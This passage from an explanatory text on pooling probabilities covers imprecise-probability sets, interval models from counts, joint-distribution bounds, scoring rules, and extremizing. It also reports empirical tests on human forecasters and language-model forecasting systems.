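This rises from 0.2 when w is 0 to 0.6 when w is 1. The group's interval is therefore 0.2 to 0.6, the same as if Daniel and Fang had updated first. Updating turns the equal mixture into one with weight 0.9 on Daniel, as in Raiffa's adjustment of the weights, but that mixture is also in the set. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result to some other kinds of updating, including a version of Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

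Mixtures are linear pools, so they can still fail to preserve independence that everyone agrees on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, one person gives X and Y probabilities of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both people treat X and Y as independent. In the equal mixture, learning Y raises the probability of X from 1/2 to 5/9. But the group's interval for X runs from 1/3 to 2/3 both before and after learning Y. Stewart and Ojea Quintana think this unchanged interval is enough, because Y is then irrelevant to the group's opinion about X.

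The smaller set fully preserves independence and also meets the other conditions. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that it may be less intuitive, but it seems to record a disagreement more faithfully, since perhaps nobody holds any of the mixtures.

Elkin and Pettigrew also show that sets of probabilities have an advantage in betting. A group that adopts the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 as its probability for a claim would pay at most 20 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and would sell the bet for at least 40 cents. No member expects to lose at either price. If the group instead adopts the average of 0.3 and buys at 30 cents, the member whose probability is 0.2 expects to lose 10 cents.

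Sets of probabilities don't combine private evidence, though. If two doctors with independent evidence both report 0.8, the set contains only 0.8, while Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5 gives 0.94. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this because evidence that only one person has isn't common ground. They want the group to become more certain by investigating rather than by pooling. That makes sense for a panel about to start a joint study, but it is much less useful for a patient who needs a diagnosis today.

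The mixtures can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. Under standard measures of accuracy, such as squared error, every distribution outside the set of mixtures, and none inside it, has an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. As Elkin and Pettigrew note, this excludes the distributions outside the set but doesn't show that all those inside belong there. Nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to score the accuracy of a whole set, so sets are difficult to test against single probabilities.

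### Intervals from counts

A set of probabilities can also represent a shortage of data. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains how this works in the imprecise beta model of the statistician Peter Walley. Instead of one beta prior, the analyst uses every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t can be anything between 0 and 1. Here t is the prior mean, and s is the number of trials that the prior counts as. After y successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

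(y + st)/(n + s)

Moving t from 0 to 1 gives the interval

y/(n + s) to (y + s)/(n + s)

The lower limit is calculated by counting the s imaginary trials as failures, and the upper limit by counting them as successes. The width is s/(n + s), so the interval runs from 0 to 1 before there are any data and is half as wide after s real trials.

For the coin sample with 70 heads in 100 tosses, s = 2 gives an interval from 70/102 to 72/102, or 0.686 to 0.706. This interval shows only how much the prediction for the next toss depends on the prior mean. The credible interval for the coin's bias is wider, from about 0.60 to 0.78 with a flat prior.

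Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. When s is 2, the set of priors includes the flat prior, Beta(1, 1). When s is 1, the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of a hypothesis can match the range of p-values from classical tests. Suppose we observe 8 successes in 10 trials and test whether the success probability is at most 0.5. Both ranges run from 0.011 to 0.055, where the p-value depends on the rule for stopping the experiment and on whether it includes the observed result.

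Unlike a flat prior, the model gives the same answer however finely we divide the outcomes. In Walley's example, six marbles are drawn from a bag and one is red. A flat prior gives a probability of 0.25 that the next one is red if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 0.2 if there are four colours. With s = 2, the model's interval is 0.125 to 0.375 in both cases.

This approach handles zero counts poorly. Experiment D, with no successes in 8 trials, gets an interval from 0 to 0.2, which excludes the 0.25 from the rough hierarchical analysis. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that the model learns too fast from zero counts when s = 2, and considers a range of values for s together with limits on t. Letting s vary from 2 to 10 and t from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the interval for D to 0.06 to 0.28. This seems more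 sensible when there is outside knowledge about the success probability, but someone has to supply the limits.

### Too little data or too much disagreement

Unlike a single probability, an interval can distinguish 1 success in 2 trials from 1,000 in 2,000. With s = 2, the intervals are 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.4995 to 0.5005, and anyone who knows s can calculate the counts from them. But a wide interval can also come from disagreement among people who have plenty of data. The table shows intervals for heads on the next toss, with s = 2 throughout.

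| Evidence | Interval now | After 50 heads in 100 more tosses |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| Two people, 70 heads in 100 and 30 in another 100, opinions kept separate | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| The same two people, counts combined | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.497 to 0.503 |

The first two intervals start out about equally wide. After a hundred new tosses, the interval for the person with little data is very narrow, but the disagreement between the other two people has only halved. Those two would need about 2,000 more tosses to narrow their interval to 0.02. If they know they are watching the same coin, they can do better immediately by exchanging their counts.

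The width of an interval is therefore a poor measure of the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two equally reliable witnesses, one who says a coin favours heads and one who says it favours tails. A group that reports an interval should also report where the interval came from.

### Objections to sets

Learning something can widen an interval of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studied this effect, called dilation, in detail. A standard example, repeated in *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), involves two coin tosses. Suppose one person is certain that the second toss will match the first, and another is certain that it will differ. Before the first toss, both give heads on the second toss a probability of exactly 0.5. After they see the first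 toss, one gives heads on the second a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. The group's interval therefore widens from the single value 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss lands.

The two people disagreed all along about how the tosses are related, and the first toss only makes that disagreement matter for the second. This is why the group loses its precise probability by looking at the first toss, although that result looks absurd. Seeing the second toss then eliminates one of the two theories. Dilation can't happen if everyone treats the two events as independent.

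Another response is to change the updating rule, since dilation depends partly on the rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) warns that the opposite effect, an interval that narrows whatever the evidence, should be just as unsettling. If every possible result would narrow the interval, the group could have narrowed it without running the experiment.

A set of probabilities may also fail to settle a decision. If a bet costs 30 cents and pays a dollar, the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 gives an expected result between a loss of 10 cents and a gain of 10 cents. A cautious rule, which chooses the option whose worst expected result is best, rejects the bet. Levi's rule allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so the group may accept or decline. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that several such decision theories exist, but the group still has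 to choose one. A set works best when all its members lead to the same action, as for the doctor who treats at any probability above 0.7 and has a range from 0.80 to 0.97.

The most damaging objection for large groups is that one extreme source can dominate the result. If 99 people report 0.6 and one reports 0.01, the linear pool with equal weights is 0.594, while the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.6. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert who knows the rule and deliberately reports an extreme value, which could leave the group with an interval as useless as 0.01 to 0.99. Stewart and Ojea Quintana would reply that people needn't seek common ground with everyone. A group can leave out an incompetent source, but an interval can't give a doubtful source only a little influence, as a weighted average can.

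### Uniting sets or intersecting them

Sometimes the sources themselves report intervals. If one gives a claim a probability of 0.2 to 0.5 and another gives it 0.4 to 0.7, the union is 0.2 to 0.7 and the intersection is 0.4 to 0.5. We use the intersection if we know that both intervals contain the correct probability, and the union if we know only that at least one does.

The decision theorist Robert Nau has criticised both the union and the intersection. Adding sources can only enlarge the union, so it comes to reflect the least informative opinions, while the intersection can only shrink and may end up empty. The intersection is empty for the two coin samples, whose intervals with s = 2 are 0.686 to 0.706 and 0.294 to 0.314. Neither interval contains 0.5, the value that all 200 tosses together support, so the union doesn't contain it either unless we fill the gap with mixtures.

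Stewart and Ojea Quintana reject intersections as a way of finding common ground. In their view, if every probability is ruled out by at least one source, the sources don't agree on what to rule out and should take the union with all its mixtures. They don't see it as a fault that the union grows as sources are added, because more people will normally have less in common. That is true, but because the union never shrinks, consulting more experts never makes the group's opinion more precise. An empty intersection is still useful to know about, because it proves that at least one interval is wrong if all of them are supposed to contain the same correct probability.

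### When sources cover different events

So far, everyone has given probabilities for the same events. Suppose instead that one source says only that X has probability 0.6, and another says only that Y has probability 0.7. Write c for the probability that both are true. The other probabilities follow:

| | Y true | Y false |
|---|---|---|
| X true | c | 0.6 − c |
| X false | 0.7 − c | c − 0.3 |

None of the four probabilities can be negative, so c must be between 0.3 and 0.6, inclusive. Every value in this range gives a possible joint distribution, meaning a probability for each combination of X and Y. Independence would give c = 0.42, but neither source has said that X and Y are independent.

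If two claims have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are true is at least the larger of 0 and p + q − 1, and at most the smaller of p and q. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They can be far apart when there are many claims. If ten claims each have probability 0.95, the probability that all ten are true can be anything from 0.5 to 0.95.

The sources may even disagree about which possibilities to consider, as scientists do during a scientific revolution. In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana proposes that the sources suspend judgement about the disputed possibilities and represents the result with a set of probabilities.

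### Reports that no joint distribution fits

With only two claims, some joint distribution always exists. With three, reports that are possible separately can be impossible together. Suppose three studies of the same kind of patient each record two of the symptoms fever, cough and rash. In every study, each symptom occurs in half of the patients, and 80% of patients have exactly one of the two symptoms. For fever and cough, the probabilities would be:

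| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No fever | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The tables for the other two pairs look the same. Each is a valid distribution, and the studies agree about how common each symptom is. But in any patient, at most two of the three pairs can differ, with one symptom present and the other absent. If someone has a fever but no cough, for example, then rash must match one of the two, whether it is present or absent. The three probabilities of a difference can therefore add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4, so no joint distribution of the three symptoms fits the reports.

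Deciding whether a joint distribution exists is called the marginal problem. In 1962, Nikolai Vorob'ev found the condition under which agreement on the overlaps always guarantees a joint distribution. The condition is that the sources can be ordered so that all the variables each source shares with earlier ones appear together in a single earlier source.

A study of fever and cough followed by a study of cough and rash meets the condition, because the two share only cough. Adding a third study of fever and rash violates the condition, because it shares fever with the first study and rash with the second. No other order of the three studies meets the condition either, because the pairs form a loop.

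A joint distribution may still exist when the condition fails, but we have to check the numbers. For example, one would exist if all three studies had found the symptoms independent. For three yes/no variables, we can use linear programming to check whether eight non-negative probabilities can reproduce all the reported figures. If no such probabilities exist, at least one report is wrong or the studies describe different populations, and it makes sense to find out which before combining anything.

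### Choosing one joint distribution

Often many joint distributions fit the reported probabilities. One way to choose among them is to maximize entropy, −Σ p log p, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits. If we know only that X has probability 0.6 and Y has probability 0.7, this method makes them independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.42.

Suppose that half of all patients have a cough, and that one study finds fever in 80% of patients with a cough and 20% of those without. A second study finds the same percentages for rash. Maximum entropy makes fever and rash independent once we know whether the patient has a cough:

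P(fever, cough, rash) = P(fever, cough) × P(cough, rash) / P(cough)

The probability of both fever and rash is then 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.34. Applying the Fréchet bounds separately to patients with and without a cough shows that any value from 0.3 to 0.5 fits the two studies equally well.

Maximum entropy is a reasonable default if a single number is necessary, but, as with the geometric pool, the result can depend on how the possibilities are listed. With no information about tomorrow's weather, it gives rain a probability of 1/2 if the list is "rain" and "no rain", but 2/3 if the list is "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain". The independence it introduces can also be dangerous. If two safety systems each fail with probability 0.01, maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail, but any value from 0 to 0.01 is consistent with the reports. If a single flood would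 disable both systems, the true probability could be 100 times the maximum-entropy answer.

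## How the combination rules perform in tests

To test combination rules, researchers collect several people's probabilities for questions whose answers later become known. They combine the probabilities by each rule and score the results against the answers.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

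Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If that probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the cost of reporting the wrong number.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier score (0.98 to 1.00), but it raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9.

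*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the average of several probabilities never scores worse than those probabilities do on average, under either the Brier score or the logarithmic score. Averaging the log-odds has this guarantee only for the logarithmic score. Suppose two people give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.62, but averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.97, which has a worse Brier score of 0.94.

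*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* connects scoring rules to pooling rules more generally, by finding the pooling rule with the largest guaranteed improvement in score over picking a forecaster at random. For reports of 0.1 and 0.5, the arithmetic average of 0.3 improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.25, which improves the expected logarithmic score by 0.11 in either case. These worst-case guarantees don't show which rule does better on real questions.

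### Why counting correct answers is not enough

For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues list common rules whose results range from 0.55 to 0.86. The average is 0.55, the geometric pool is 0.57, the multiplicative pool is 0.63, and the probability that at least one of two independent events happens is 0.86. Because all of these are above 0.5, a simpler test that counted how often the combined probability falls on the right side of 0.5 would score these rules the same on this example.

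The first three rules always agree about the side when there are two reports, p and q. The average is above 1/2 exactly when p + q > 1. The multiplicative pool is above 1/2 exactly when

pq > (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + pq

and subtracting pq from both sides leaves p + q > 1 again. The geometric pool compares the square roots of the same two products, so its condition is the same too.

This stops being true with three reports. For 0.01, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.54 but the geometric pool is 0.35.

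Even with two reports, the rules can lead to different decisions at other thresholds. For example, someone who pays for a check whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.2 may order it under one rule but not another. Tammet and colleagues explain that the Brier score gives equal weight to every such threshold, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

### What the wrong rule costs

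Tammet and colleagues simulated several ways in which two reports could arise and measured each rule's loss compared with the correct probability. The table gives the losses in bits, using the base-2 logarithmic score.

| How the reports arise | Average | Geometric | Multiplicative | At least one of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right for a different case, and either case may apply | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
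| Independent evidence, prior of 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Independent evidence, but both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| Chances of success in two independent attempts, where one success is enough | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |

Each rule is exactly right in one row. The first row applies, for example, to a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, with a separate probability for each.

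These losses can be converted into money for a gambler who bets everything she has each round, at even odds, splitting it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her probabilities. When the evidence is independent, a gambler who averages the reports loses 0.089 bits per round relative to one who multiplies them, so after 100 rounds she has 1/478 as much money.

With a prior of 0.3 instead of 0.5, multiplying without dividing out the prior loses 0.056 bits. In the first three rows, which all concern reports on a single claim, the geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is a fairly safe choice if one of these three situations applies and we don't know which. Real sources may fit none of them.

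### General-knowledge questions

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, tested ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, on 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Each person chose an answer and gave a probability of at least 0.5 that it was right. The groups answered 20 questions without contact and 80 under four kinds of contact, from exchanging written estimates to talking until they agreed. The table shows Seaver's scores converted to Brier scores.

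| Forecast | Before contact | After contact |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.253 | 0.230 |
| Average | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Geometric pool | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.253 | 0.276 |
| Answer agreed by the group | – | 0.222 |

Before contact, the individuals scored slightly worse than someone who says 0.5 every time. A well-calibrated person should never expect to score worse than that, so these people were probably overconfident. Both kinds of averaging scored considerably better than the individuals, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Multiplying gave no improvement over the individuals, as we would expect with overconfident people who may also share misconceptions.

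Discussion made the groups' probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated. Seaver concluded that simple averaging without discussion is often good enough, and it takes much less of the experts' time.

### Extremizing

Many forecasting studies have found that averages are too close to 0.5. Extremizing corrects this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor d above 1:

combined log-odds = d × average log-odds

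If every source gives 0.7, an extremizing factor of 2 raises the combined probability to 0.84. With k sources, a factor of 1 gives the geometric pool and a factor of k gives the multiplicative pool, so extremizing usually means choosing a factor between 1 and k.

One reason to extremize is that forecasters have different private information. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that a sensible forecaster who knows she is missing information will stay closer to 0.5. If many people say 0.6 for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident, even if each forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

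The other reason is that individuals may be underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0.5 than their own evidence justifies. In that case extremizing would help even if they all had the same evidence.

Baron and colleagues also describe a distortion that affects averages of probabilities but not medians. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.99, and two people make equal and opposite errors on the log-odds scale, reporting 0.999 and 0.91. Their average is only 0.95, because a probability can fall much further below 0.99 than it can rise above it.

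In the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, the best factor was 2 for two calibrated sources with independent evidence and 1 for two with identical evidence. When both sources had independent evidence but each reported half the log-odds its evidence justified, the best factor was 4. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, but a loss of 0.044 bits remained. No single factor is right in that case, because the correction depends on whether the shared and private observations agree.

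### The geopolitical tournament

Baron and colleagues used the first year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which 1,973 people gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half, based on how forecasters rated their own expertise. They then multiplied the log-odds of the mean or median probability by a factor, choosing the one that gave the best Brier score across 80 yes/no questions.

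| Forecasters | Combined by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These scores are probably twice what they would be on the scale used above. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains that the tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2.

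The pattern fits the private-information explanation. Experts needed less extremizing, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. The median needed less than the mean because it avoids the distortion near 0 and 1. After extremizing, the less expert half did better than the experts. But Baron and colleagues chose each factor using the same questions on which they scored it, so the improvements are somewhat overstated. They also mention finding factors below 1 in later research, presumably because those forecasts were already too extreme.

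Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremized the average log-odds of more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events and did better than several widely used rules. According to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*, these rules included the mean, the median and the ordinary logarithmic pool, and the best extremizing factors were between 1.161 and 3.921. If the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.7, factors in this range give a final probability between 0.73 and 0.97.

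### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where people can see the community's forecast before giving their own. An informal comparison covered 847 resolved yes/no questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question, and gave more weight to recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
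| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average log-odds × 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice of rule. Without that weighting, averaging log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.130. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

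A smaller factor of 1.5 improved the results on recent questions, but some factor will always improve the score of past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. By the site's measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would have been too large for the later ones. A fairer test chose the factor from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the results were almost indistinguishable from those of the median and the plain average log-odds.

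Averaging log-odds may have scored better partly because it gives more extreme probabilities than averaging probabilities. When each average used its own best factor, the two had the same Brier score, and the log-odds average did better only on the logarithmic score.

### Recent studies

Most of the new evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can forecast thousands of questions cheaply. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and makes ten separate forecasts for each question. Its results on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, were:

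| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Average log-odds × √3 | 0.1085 |
| Log-odds of the average × √3 | 0.1076 |

This supports the earlier findings that averaging helps, that the mean and median differ little, and that extremizing can help further. The factor of √3, about 1.73, came from earlier theoretical work. The best factor would have been 2.27 for this system and was 1.72 on the same benchmark for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A factor fitted to a different set of questions gave a score of 0.1104, better than no extremizing but worse than using √3.

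The ten forecasts came from the same system, so they differed only in what each search found and in random variation. They therefore contained less private information to recover than forecasts from a human crowd, and underconfidence probably explains much of the gain.

*AIA Forecaster* also reports a test of linear pools, with fitted weights, that combined the system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. On one set of questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but a pool with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. On another set, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and pooling them gave 0.079, worse than the system alone. A less accurate source can therefore improve a forecast, but only if it adds information that the better source lacks.

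*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested weighted sums of two forecasters' probabilities, using 70 language-model forecasters in 16 comparison groups. The pairs excluded each group's best forecaster, and the weights were learned from separate questions. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best single forecaster. Each group had about 70 pairs, so this shows that good pairs exist, not that a typical pair does as well. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

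Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Douven in which rules learned from data outperformed the standard pools for fifteen language models. This seems plausible when there are many past questions to learn from, because a learned rule can adjust for sources that repeat each other.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports an attempt to improve averages and medians of human forecasts by keeping only the 10 or 20 forecasts with the best written explanations out of 30 on each question. The gains were inconsistent, so this method doesn't yet seem a dependable alternative to using everyone's forecasts.

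### What a winning rule reveals about the sources

These tests show how particular sources behaved, and the results may not apply to others. Multiplying failed for Seaver's students, but it would be the right rule for two calibrated doctors with independent evidence and a prior of 0.5.

The best extremizing factor for a crowd can have several explanations. In the model of correlated sources, a factor of 2 is right for a large crowd of calibrated forecasters if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. It is also right if everyone has the same evidence and reports half the log-odds it justifies. The scores would be the same in both cases, but sharing evidence would make the first crowd more confident and remove the need to extremize, while the second crowd would learn nothing and its best factor would still be 2.

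Small tests can also favour extremizing by luck. Suppose the correct probability is 0.9 for each of ten independent questions, and extremizing raises it to 0.95. This worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0925. But it improves the score on every question where the event happens, so extremizing scores better on the test if all ten events happen, which has a 35% chance.
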